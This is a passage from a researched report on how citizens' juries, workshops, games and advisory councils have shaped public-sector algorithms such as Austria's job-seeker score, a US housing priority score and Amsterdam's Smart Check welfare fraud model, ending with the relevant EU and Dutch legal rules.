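| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, almost all jurors chose accuracy. They argued that a correct diagnosis saves lives, that a bad match wastes a kidney and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. For recruitment they cared less about accuracy, because they did not think a job necessarily had one best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. In criminal justice they worried about biased data, doubted that software could judge such complicated matters and wanted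 officers to be able to discuss the decision with the offender. Some jurors disagreed, arguing that people are biased too and that a more accurate system would protect the public.

Other differences between the scenarios may also help to explain the votes. One juror said of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is true of the winners, but a patient whom the system keeps passing over might want to know why. Jurors seem to have thought mainly about people who got good news in the health scenarios, and about people who got bad news in the other two. A job seeker who is denied a training course because of a low score is getting bad news.

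Trust in the institution may be another reason. The earlier RSA jury also supported automated decisions in the National Health Service, apparently because its members trusted the service and knew it was short of money. They were much warier of facial recognition by the police. Automated decisions in employment offices might get a reaction closer to the one the police got, but neither project covered these offices.

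The two juries agreed closely on everything except recruitment. In Manchester, six jurors voted for each system, while in Coventry, 14 of the 18 chose system B. Both juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators. If the organisers had convened only the Coventry jury, they would have reported a clear public preference for partial explanation, which the Manchester jury did not share. Jurors influence one another over five days, so a single jury's vote may reflect that week's discussions as much as public opinion. The disagreement over recruitment is especially awkward for an employment service looking for guidance, because it is the nearest of the four scenarios to job-seeker scoring.

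The voting method can also affect the result. In criminal justice, System A came first with 15 votes, but the eight people who chose C cared more about accuracy, so they would presumably have preferred B to A. If all eight did, B would have beaten A by 21 votes to 15 in a choice between the two. Asking jurors to rank the three systems would have shown whether a majority preferred B to A.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid a general rule that always entitles people to an explanation, and consider separate rules for different fields. They contrast their jurors with 170 doctors in an earlier survey, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. But that survey did not mention any loss of accuracy, so the two groups answered different questions.

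### Recommendations that recur

Three of the projects produced general advice, and much of it is similar.

| Subject | RSA jury | Norwegian workshop | Snohomish assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | Human oversight of significant decisions | AI can supplement professionals but not always replace them | People make the final decisions |
| Stakes | Safeguards in proportion to the possible harm | Start where the consequences are small | Audit riskier systems on a different schedule |
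| Personal data | Collect no more than necessary and anonymise it | Strong security and privacy | A data safety plan and legal recourse after a leak |

The RSA jury and the Snohomish assembly also both wanted people to know when software is involved and to be able to appeal. The Snohomish recommendation most relevant to benefits is that whenever an algorithm's result harms a resident, a county employee should check the result by hand and offer a way to appeal. Barrett and Greene present it as one of the proposals with more than 95% support, which would mean that at most one of the 29 members did not vote for it. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that members did not want AI alone to decide on people's rights or benefits. The article was written with the help of AI, so it is weaker evidence than the quoted text of the recommendations, but the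 two are consistent.

Caution about prediction is less common than caution about high stakes. The Norwegians stated caution about prediction as a general principle. The British jurors were wary of predicting who would reoffend, but did not object to software that predicts whether a kidney will suit a patient. They seem to have been worried by predictions about how people will behave, based on data they thought subjective. Whether someone finds work depends on employers' behaviour as well as the job-seeker's, so the same worry would probably apply to predicting it.

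The panels differed more over what AI should be used for. The Norwegian Board of Technology lists advice to simplify services, give everyone equal access to them, share solutions between municipalities and spend any savings on better services. In Snohomish, panelists argued about jobs, and a recommendation fell one vote short. RSA jurors were open to software that helps decide on pay rises and promotions, because they thought it might assess them without bias.

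Panels in different countries gave similar advice, which suggests that it does not depend on one group's peculiarities. The witnesses may still have influenced it, because specialists in AI ethics also tend to recommend human oversight, privacy and audits. General statements also attract agreement more easily. The only Snohomish proposal with unanimous support was that the county should weigh the alternatives and use AI only if it is the best solution, a condition few people seem likely to oppose.

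### Is the advice too general to use?

A critic could argue that such recommendations teach designers very little, and the Austrian AMS algorithm offers some support for this view. A counsellor was to make the final decision and the responsible ministry had promised outside monitoring, so the AMS could have endorsed most of the advice in the table without changing the algorithm's coefficients.

The Snohomish rule about harmful results would have required more, because job-seekers had no legal right to appeal against their score. But the AMS would first have had to decide which results were harmful, since either a low or a high score could have meant less support than a middling one. The RSA jury's condition that training data must be unbiased is even harder to apply. If employers hired fewer women over 50, accurate records would show it, and a designer could not tell from the jury's advice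 whether to keep that information, adjust for it or leave it out.

More specific advice can go wrong in another way. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. In the published Austrian figures, 15% of the low predictions and 20% of the high ones turned out wrong. The 15% limit would barely have allowed the low predictions and would have ruled out the high ones, while a limit near 5% would have ruled out both. Neither limit makes much sense for a forecast, because some predictions in each range would turn out wrong even if every probability were exactly right.

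County councillor Jared Mead expected some of the assembly's ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be ones that politicians could not have thought of. Youngblood was more confident. In a separate interview with Barrett and Greene, she called the recommendations "pretty implementable" because they did not involve creating a department or banning data centres, and the council could turn them into law. She is clearly right about some of them. For example, an official would know how to act on the recommendation that a chatbot must immediately identify itself as AI. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

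The assembly also recommended a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan the audits. Members could not have done this for every system in three weekends, and new systems will appear. But the board would take over many of the value judgements the assembly was held to make, so it matters a good deal how the county would choose the residents on it.

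Much of the vagueness comes from the questions jurors are asked. The British jurors gave definite answers because they were considering three specific systems. An employment service could do the same with its own model. For example, it could show a jury three versions of the Austrian equation, which count care obligations for women only, for everyone or for nobody, and say how many people each version would move between groups and what support they would gain or lose. The jurors would not have to estimate coefficients, and the designers could use their answer.

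## Taking part as a job-seeker, claimant or caseworker

A randomly drawn jury on job-seeker scoring may well include nobody whom the system would score. If 5% of adults are unemployed, a jury of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of including no unemployed people and a 38% chance of including exactly one. An assembly would need 124 members to be 95% sure of having at least three. Smaller sections of the population are even more likely to be missing. If one adult in 100 is a job-seeker with care obligations, 82% of juries of 20 would include nobody in that position.

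### Selection by lot or seats for those affected

Defenders of a pure lottery, with no reserved seats, can argue that it stops the agency from picking grateful clients and campaigners from picking angry ones, and that it gives all citizens the same chance of a say in how the state spends their money. They can add that people who could gain or lose a training course have an interest in the outcome, and that one job-seeker in a reserved seat cannot speak for the others. In Vienna, job-seekers were evenly split over the AMS algorithm.

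But the other members are not impartial either. Most of them pay for the service and do not currently need it, so they may prefer a cheaper one. They may also overlook problems they have never had. Ahrweiler and her colleagues describe how developers fail vulnerable groups by not noticing that a product will affect them, or by designing it for what they imagine the group needs. Jurors could easily make the same mistakes.

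Panels may also miss the people who have most reason to distrust the software. In *Participatory AI in marginalized communities* (el Moussaoui, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft, a municipal official said that white participants dominated the municipality's citizen panels. The Dutch childcare benefits affair gave people with a migrant background particular reason for distrust.

Caseworkers know many job-seekers but cannot stand in for them. In Vienna, people who worked in the field supported the algorithm much less often than job-seekers did.

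An agency could keep the lottery but draw, for example, half the members from the population register and half from its own list of clients. The clients would still be chosen at random, and they would not be outnumbered. The drawback is that their invitation would come from the office that pays their benefits. Standing bodies such as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients are another option. Their members can learn the subject over several years, but may gradually become less typical of the people they represent.

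The better choice of participants probably depends on the question. A general lottery suits the question of whether the state should spend most on people with middling chances, because this concerns everyone who pays for the service or may one day need it. Questions about whether a questionnaire makes sense, or how a low score would affect someone who has just lost a job, should go to people who have been in that position.

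### What job-seekers in Berlin wanted

Scott, Wang and colleagues' *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (2022) reports on a follow-up to the experts' workshop that Delobelle and colleagues described. In October 2021, some of the same researchers met 13 unemployed migrants in Berlin. The participants came from ten countries and were aged 27 to 57, and most had refugee status. All were attending an 18-month training course that the employment service paid for.

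The participants worked in three groups with poster-sized screenshots of the employment service's website and drew in what they thought was missing, such as a choice of languages, a chat with counsellors and a quicker way to find current vacancies. They then reviewed a translation of the questionnaire behind the Dutch Work Profiler, which asks people about their ability to work and how they look for jobs. Finally, they played consultants who had to argue for new services.

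Most participants did not object to profiling. They assumed it would resemble the skills tests they had taken before and would help them find their way in the German job market. One said a good result would give them energy and a bad one would show them what to improve. Another expected a low score to make them give up. The Austrian model would have disappointed even the first participant, because job-seekers could not change most of its inputs.

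Participants' support was conditional. One warned that job-seekers were already under enough pressure and that a new way of adding to it would not work. Participants also wanted to talk to a person who treated them with respect and had time to get to know them. Some described helpful counsellors, but one said she had to stand outside the door during an appointment, and another, who had a degree, was offered supermarket jobs.

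Scott and colleagues conclude that minor adjustments to existing tools are not enough, and that employment services should first change their role from guarding resources to guiding people. The job-seekers did not go that far, but the conclusion fits their main condition for accepting a score, which was that it should guide them. The Dutch and Austrian services, by contrast, wanted scores to help decide who gets scarce support.

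The participants may have been more favourable than other job-seekers because the employment service had already agreed to fund their training. People whose applications it had refused might have spoken quite differently about both counsellors and profiling.

### Where Danish caseworkers would use software

*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) reports on an October 2019 workshop with 35 to 40 Danish caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in a job centre. After an introduction to AI, the caseworkers discussed an invented case. It followed a 40-year-old with two children, an education in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression, who went from being ready for a job to not being ready for one. The caseworkers voted on whether software should have a part in four of the decisions in the case.

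| Decision | Software may decide | Software may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move to a less demanding internship after a health evaluation | 1 | 13 | 7 |

More than three-quarters of the votes were for advice. But only 21 to 23 people voted on each decision, so at least a third of those present apparently did not vote.

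Caseworkers mainly wanted advice that would help them in negotiations. A job centre has to pay for medical reports and managers must approve the expense, so a recommendation from software might help a caseworker get a report approved. Software might also help persuade an unemployed person to accept an internship, because the caseworker could say that internships had benefited most people in the same situation. The job-seeker in Berlin who worried about pressure might well object to this use.

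Requesting medical records, which had looked like the easiest decision to automate, sounded much harder when Flügge and colleagues later interviewed caseworkers. One had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital and explained that doctors may still be working on a diagnosis when the job centre gets involved. A client may also take the request as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker might sensibly wait. The researchers conclude that even caseworkers risk oversimplifying their own decisions when they consider them in the abstract. An agency that only asked its staff for a show of hands could therefore automate the wrong decision with their approval.

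Job-seeker scoring usually forecasts who will stay unemployed, but none of the four decisions was a forecast of this kind. Denmark's labour market agency had already developed such a forecast, but the researchers observed that caseworkers struggled to understand it and were unsure of its value. Their doubt makes sense, because knowing that a client is at high risk of long-term unemployment gives a caseworker little help in deciding whether to continue an internship for another 14 days.

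Some caseworkers feared they would lose their skills, like people who always rely on satellite navigation. One welcomed advice from the software but did not want it stored in the file, because he still had to make the decision himself.

### Comic storyboards about a housing score

Newer evidence comes from caseworkers who already worked with a score, though in homeless services. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied an American county that had used an algorithm for more than two years to decide who should get scarce housing first. The algorithm uses the county's records to predict the chance that, within 12 months, someone who stays homeless will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a psychiatric hospital or go to jail. It then scores the person from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater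 risk.

The researchers turned the county's long technical reports into eight comic strips, one for each stage of building and using the software. Each strip set the scene and then had a blank panel with an open question, such as what the model should treat as a sign of harm. Participants answered the question and heard anonymous answers from earlier participants before seeing the last panel, which showed what the county had actually done.

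The 21 participants were four county workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Each met the researchers alone, for 108 minutes on average, so nobody had to criticise the county in front of its staff. The groups could still respond to each other's ideas.

Their criticisms were specific enough for a designer to investigate. County workers said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold, while others stop going because they have moved to a tent. The health of those who stop may be getting worse even as their records suggest they need less help. Free clinics do not keep track of medical records, so the model may miss people who rely on those clinics. One man had left hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. Someone who avoids hospitals after such an experience would look healthier in the data.

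A service provider noticed that hospital stays are expensive for public institutions and suspected that the model measured costs to institutions more than harm to people. Participants disagreed about whether the system should consider race. One service provider thought a system that ignored it could not be fair, while several unhoused participants wanted the county to leave it out.

These criticisms do not show that the algorithm was worse than the questionnaire it replaced. The questionnaire asked people whether they exchanged sex for money, and the county feared answering could retraumatise them. The county still used an adapted version of the questionnaire as a back-up, and one participant thought being good at tests had helped them get housing. But an analyst could test several of the criticisms, for example by checking what happened to people after their hospital visits suddenly stopped.

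The county workers could override a score they thought was wrong by using the back-up questionnaire or requesting priority for a client, but they said the county discouraged this. One was working hard to get help for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and had a score of three. The same worker reported that the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". This suggests that the authority to override a score, on which the Austrian court relied, can be weaker in daily work than on paper.

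Participants also learned from the strips. A formerly or currently homeless participant decided to send the county updated medical documents. A county worker planned to explain scores more openly to clients, and some service providers contacted the county about the problems they had found. Service providers used to be able to discuss the questions in the old questionnaire at least once a year, but they said this stopped when the algorithm was introduced.

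### Safe spaces in nine countries

The storyboards made a technical subject easier to discuss. The AI FORA project, which produced Ahrweiler's 2025 volume, focused more on where people met. It studied social services in Spain, unemployment services in Estonia, asylum procedures in Germany, subsidies in Iran, food distribution in India, cash transfers in Nigeria, support for veterans in Ukraine, a virtual nursing home in China and mental health services in the United States.

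The project held its "safe spaces" in Benedictine monasteries so that vulnerable people could take part as equals in designing the technology. Ahrweiler and her co-authors argue that organisers should agree on the language and rules of such meetings and deal with power differences, including those within a vulnerable group.

A monastery has an advantage as a venue because it does not pay participants' benefits. It may still not feel neutral to some people, particularly those of another religion or none. Researchers could test the effect of the venue by inviting similar people to a monastery, a library and a job centre, then comparing how many came and how freely they criticised the agency.

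The variety of countries is useful because people disagree about what a fair assessment should consider. The Spanish study describes an approach that covers an applicant's whole life history, whereas the Austrian model covered the previous four years. Someone who had left work a decade earlier to care for a parent might be assessed more fairly under the Spanish approach, but would also have to disclose more.

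### A fairness game in Estonia

The Estonian team turned job-seeker scoring into a game, which Männiste, Vihalemm and Trumm describe in chapter 5 of Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (2026). Eighteen master's students in Tartu played clients and consultants of an unemployment office for four hours in October 2024. They were aged 28 to 52, and none had used the real service.

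Fifteen students played clients, each with one of three profiles: a young job-seeker, one with serious health problems and one with several dependants. The team chose these profiles because its earlier research on the Estonian service had found that the real software did not assess such difficulties or could not easily do so. The other three students played consultants and interviewed the clients, while researchers calculated the scores.

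In the first round, clients got one point for each year of work experience, three for fluent Estonian, one for each further language they spoke fluently and three for a driving licence. A master's degree was worth five points, a bachelor's degree three and school alone one. Clients with more than 20 points went into the green category, those with fewer than 10 into the red and the rest into the yellow. The category determined how much support the client would receive.

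Players did not know these rules until the round was over. They then had to agree on up to two changes from a prepared list, and in the third round they could apply all of them. The changes had large effects:

- **Work experience:** it now earned at most five points, and the thresholds fell to 10 and 5.
- **Dependants:** each child or adult in the client's care cost three points.
- **Health:** the consultant deducted up to 10 points, depending on how serious the problem seemed.
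- **Time out of work:** each month cost half a point.

For example, a driver with 20 years' experience, fluent Estonian, a licence and only school education starts with 27 points, well into the green category. The new rule for work experience reduces this to 12, which is still green. If he also has a bad back, his category depends on how many points the consultant deducts for it. Losing one point leaves him green, losing four makes him yellow and losing eight makes him red.

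Players noticed this problem because clients with the same profile got different results from different consultants. They also found that the longer list of factors described individuals better. With it, those playing clients argued more about their own characters' needs and less about how to share out support fairly. The extra factors may have caused this, but by the third round players had also had more time to identify with their characters.

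Players wanted the software to work differently, not just to use more data. They suggested that it choose each question based on previous answers and match people's skills to particular jobs instead of giving them a general employability score. They wanted consultants to be able to add facts from the conversation. Some worried that if the office published all the rules, people with good digital skills would learn to trick the system.

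The game is a promising way to explain a scoring system, because players see the consequences of a rule soon after they choose it. Its results are weak evidence of what job-seekers want, because the students who played already knew about the problems of automated decisions, and a red result did not affect their income. The researchers recommend including service users and frontline workers next time.

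### Cooking and tax fraud in Dutch community centres

In the Netherlands, el Moussaoui went to community centres in a neighbourhood he came from to reach people whom panels usually miss. Eleven elderly people in two groups took part, nearly all of Surinamese descent. He introduced algorithms with familiar examples such as recipes and route planners, then read out seven pairs of statements. One statement in each pair was about food and the other usually about the Dutch tax authority. For instance, participants discussed whether Coca-Cola may keep its recipe secret, and then whether the tax authority may keep its methods secret.

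People talked readily about food and often disagreed. They found the statements about the tax authority harder to understand, and one participant became so uncomfortable that el Moussaoui skipped a statement. The food questions evidently helped to start a conversation, but they may not have measured the same values as the tax statements, since experimenting with a recipe carries little risk.

Participants then saw a slider that made an imaginary fraud check more or less strict. At one setting, the check caught 33 of 100 fraudsters and accused nobody falsely. At the strictest, it caught all 100 but also accused 11 innocent people. Most participants would rather let fraudsters go than accuse innocent people. One participant in the first group wanted to catch as many as possible and thought innocent people could defend themselves in court. When el Moussaoui suggested that a false accusation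 might mean only a letter that the authority would withdraw within a month, a participant in the second group was willing to accept five false accusations, but not 11. Another would accept none.

Real fraud checks can be much less accurate than this. At the strictest setting, about one in ten of the people accused was innocent, whereas most of the people flagged in the German credit example were reliable payers. Participants who refused to accept 11 false accusations would presumably object even more to a less accurate system.

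El Moussaoui did not involve the municipality, on the advice of a municipal official. This may well have helped participants speak freely, since one said everybody was scared of the tax authority, but it also meant no official or designer was there to hear them. An organiser could get some of the benefits of both approaches by holding the first meeting without officials and letting participants decide what to pass on.

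### What keeps people from taking part

Claimants may fear that criticism will cost them their benefits. Kuo and colleagues told participants that the research was independent of the county. They recruited people with experience of homelessness through workers those people already knew, and used a fictional character so that nobody had to talk about their own life. Participants did criticise the county, some of them sharply. But the researchers designed these steps mainly to address stigma and unequal power, and did not measure whether participants still feared for their benefits. Recruiting through service workers may also have left out clients who get on badly with those workers. A written guarantee that the agency will never learn who took part would address the fear more directly, but none of these projects seems to have tested one.

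Taking part also requires time. The Berlin job-seekers received 25 euros, the most a student-led project could afford, and met on a regular training day so they did not have to give up another day. The American participants received $60, or about $33 an hour, which is more than twice the hourly rate of the Snohomish County assembly. Kuo and colleagues recruited 12 people who had experienced homelessness, although trusted contacts may have helped as much as the money. Organisers should also check that payment will not reduce participants' benefits.

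Language was the most common complaint in Berlin. Even the translated Dutch questionnaire was too difficult, and one participant asked for the simplified German that some government websites use. Participants had found it much easier to deal with officials when they had an interpreter with them. In the Netherlands, a community centre had assured el Moussaoui that a group of about 20 men spoke enough Dutch, but most could not follow his presentation. One of them summarised it for the others in their own language. This gave them the gist but was not enough for a discussion, and el Moussaoui did not continue with the group. Comic strips with short captions worked better for people with limited reading skills, judging by the detailed criticism of the housing score, but somebody who does not speak the language would still need an interpreter.

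Discouragement is harder to deal with because the material can cause it, as the cards may have done for the job-seekers in Vienna. The Estonian researchers gave players invented profiles and told clients only what would happen to them next, not their scores. Players became strongly involved in their characters' problems. But the players were students, who had less reason to feel hurt than real job-seekers, so this method still needs testing with people looking for work. Meeting people one at a time, as Kuo and colleagues did, at least spares them the embarrassment of struggling in front of strangers.

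Some people would rather abolish the system than improve it. Ahrweiler and her co-authors warn of "participation washing", which means consulting people without giving them real influence. Kuo and colleagues partly avoided this by including a strip about the problem the county was trying to solve, before those about data and models. Some participants rejected ranking people for housing at all and said the county should provide more homes or prevent homelessness. Participants also proposed other uses for the same data, such as finding services a person could already get and sparing people from having to keep retelling their story. The Estonian players, by contrast, could choose only from a list of changes to the score.

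Organisers could first ask whether the agency should use the system and record the answer. They could then ask what the agency should change if it goes ahead anyway. That way, a job-seeker who opposes scoring could suggest removing the deduction for mothers without the agency counting her as a supporter.

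## How public advice reaches the decision, or fails to

Public advice can change a plan only if it reaches someone with the power to change it, and early enough. Most participants in the studies of job-seeker scoring were not advising anyone with that power. The groups in Vienna voted on an algorithm that a regulator had already halted, and the Norwegian deliberative poll asked about uses of AI that no agency had adopted. Researchers organised both exercises, so no official owed the participants a reply.

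In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, published an eight-rung "ladder" that ranks such arrangements by how much power citizens get. She did not count the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. On the next three, which she called tokenism, officials inform people, consult them or give them seats on an advisory board, but still make the decision. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, starting with partnership, where officials have to negotiate with them. The ladder implies that more power for participants is always better, which is doubtful if fifteen people would be deciding how to spend everybody's taxes. It is still useful for distinguishing between telling people about a system, asking their opinion and letting them stop it.

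### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, benefit recipients advised the city on Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) while it was still being built. The model was meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

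Caseworkers already screened applications by hand and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

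The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which, like the Austrian points system, lets staff look up how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

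The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

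Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, given that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

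More accurate software would not have answered the objection about proportionality. The council seems to have asked whether so little fraud justified this kind of checking at all, while the city was comparing Smart Check with its own caseworkers. The city had a reasonable reply, since caseworkers were going to check every application anyway, and until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home. A better filter would have spared some honest people an investigation.

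The team reduced the number of variables and removed age and others that might discriminate, but carried on with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, confirms that its members distrusted the plan from the start, though this does not make their objections wrong.

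The council then stopped taking part. Its members avoided appearing to endorse the project, but they were no longer involved in May 2022, when the team discovered that its first model was biased against migrants and men.

### A bias that changed direction

How biased the first model was depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

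| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure and 70% worse off by the third, which is the one an honest applicant would probably care about. Dutch applicants were worse off by the last. The gap looks smaller by the second measure than by the third because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so the model could wrongly flag a smaller share of them. Neither account of the consultation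 mentions officials asking the Participation Council which measure to use.

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to the rest. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The model could pick up a link between nationality and errors from other characteristics, and the reweighting weakened that link. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

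The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations and was hardly more likely than caseworkers to find applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so a model trained on those cases would tend to flag too many people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

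Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. If the error rate were higher, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

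This may be why Openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, which contradicts the journalists. The journalists' account seems more reliable on this point, because they explain their method and used results that the city calculated for them. But the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so neither side can compare it with how caseworkers would have handled the same applications.

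### What ended the project

Several people and bodies told the city to stop or agreed that it should, but they had very different powers.

| Who | Power over the project | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Could advise | Called for an end in March 2022 |
| Hans de Zwart, outside adviser | Could advise | Called for an end in early November 2023 |
| Rutger Groot Wassink, alderman for social affairs | Could stop it | Stopped it in late November 2023 |
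| City council | Could demand a stop and dismiss the alderman | Agreed with his decision in April 2024 |

The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. Informing ranks below consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, so this puts the elected representatives below the benefit recipients, whom officials had consulted.

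Groot Wassink said he stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. He told the city council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model.

The Participation Council's advice therefore probably changed the model more than it changed the decision. Twenty months passed between its letter and the end of the pilot, and the alderman's reason for ending it was a test result that did not exist when the Participation Council wrote. If the model had passed, the city might well have continued, although the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. But Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials ended the project "as political pressure mounted",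 and a written objection from benefit recipients may have added to that pressure. The city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, as Openresearch.amsterdam points out, but the politicians may have reached them independently.

The city estimates that it spent 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always argued that the existing system discriminated too. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

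The Participation Council ended at about the same time as Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the decision to abolish the council, attributes the abolition to an evaluation that found it was not functioning properly. The city's executive proposed abolishing the council on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot. Although the timing looks bad, the city had to evaluate the council every three years anyway, and the decision does not mention Smart Check.

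A new advisory council followed in 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) bars members of the previous council from joining, to give other people a turn. The old rules reserved at least a third of the seats for benefit recipients. Since Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city has aimed to fill at least six of up to 12 seats with recipients or representatives of their organisations, so the council could have no recipients.

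### How a court stopped SyRI

In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a similar system, SyRI, for reasons close to those in the Participation Council's letter. SyRI let public authorities combine data about residents' work, benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Parliament had passed the law behind it with little debate, and no citizens' panel had considered it.

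Civil rights organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers, sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that the law did not justify such an intrusion into private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor residents could check whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

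The SyRI plaintiffs won on proportionality and transparency, two of the three grounds on which the Participation Council asked Amsterdam to stop Smart Check. Unlike the council's advice, the court's ruling was binding. But a lawsuit requires money, time and a legal flaw to challenge, and this one succeeded more than five years after the SyRI rules took effect. The same arguments might not have worked against Smart Check, because Amsterdam disclosed its model and tested it for bias.

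Like the Austrian courts, the Hague judges could rule only on whether the system was lawful. They left the government free to write another law. They could not suggest, as de Zwart later did to Amsterdam, that the state look for people who do not claim benefits they are entitled to.

### What the law requires

European and national rules give people affected by these systems several openings to be heard, but none gives them a veto.

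| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Since May 2018 | Seeking the views of affected people on risky data processing, "where appropriate" | Following or publishing those views |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 | Assessing the risks to affected groups before first use | Asking those groups |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 19 | For parties that have ratified it, once it is in force | Seeking to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI | Consultation on any particular system |
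| Dutch Participation Act, Article 47 | Now | Local rules that let benefit recipients advise early, with information and support | Accepting their advice |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then report the result to a supervisory authority. Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk because it helped to assess applications for benefits.

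The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act would have obliged most organisations to involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. The final Act mentions such involvement only in its preamble, as something organisations "could" do. An agency can therefore complete the assessment without talking to any claimants.

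Agencies also have more time to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for this type of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 27 and the Article 26 duty to notify people are both in the third section. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendment postponed the duties without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. A claimants' organisation could complain that the Act demands too little, since it doesn't require agencies to involve the people at risk in assessing the risk.

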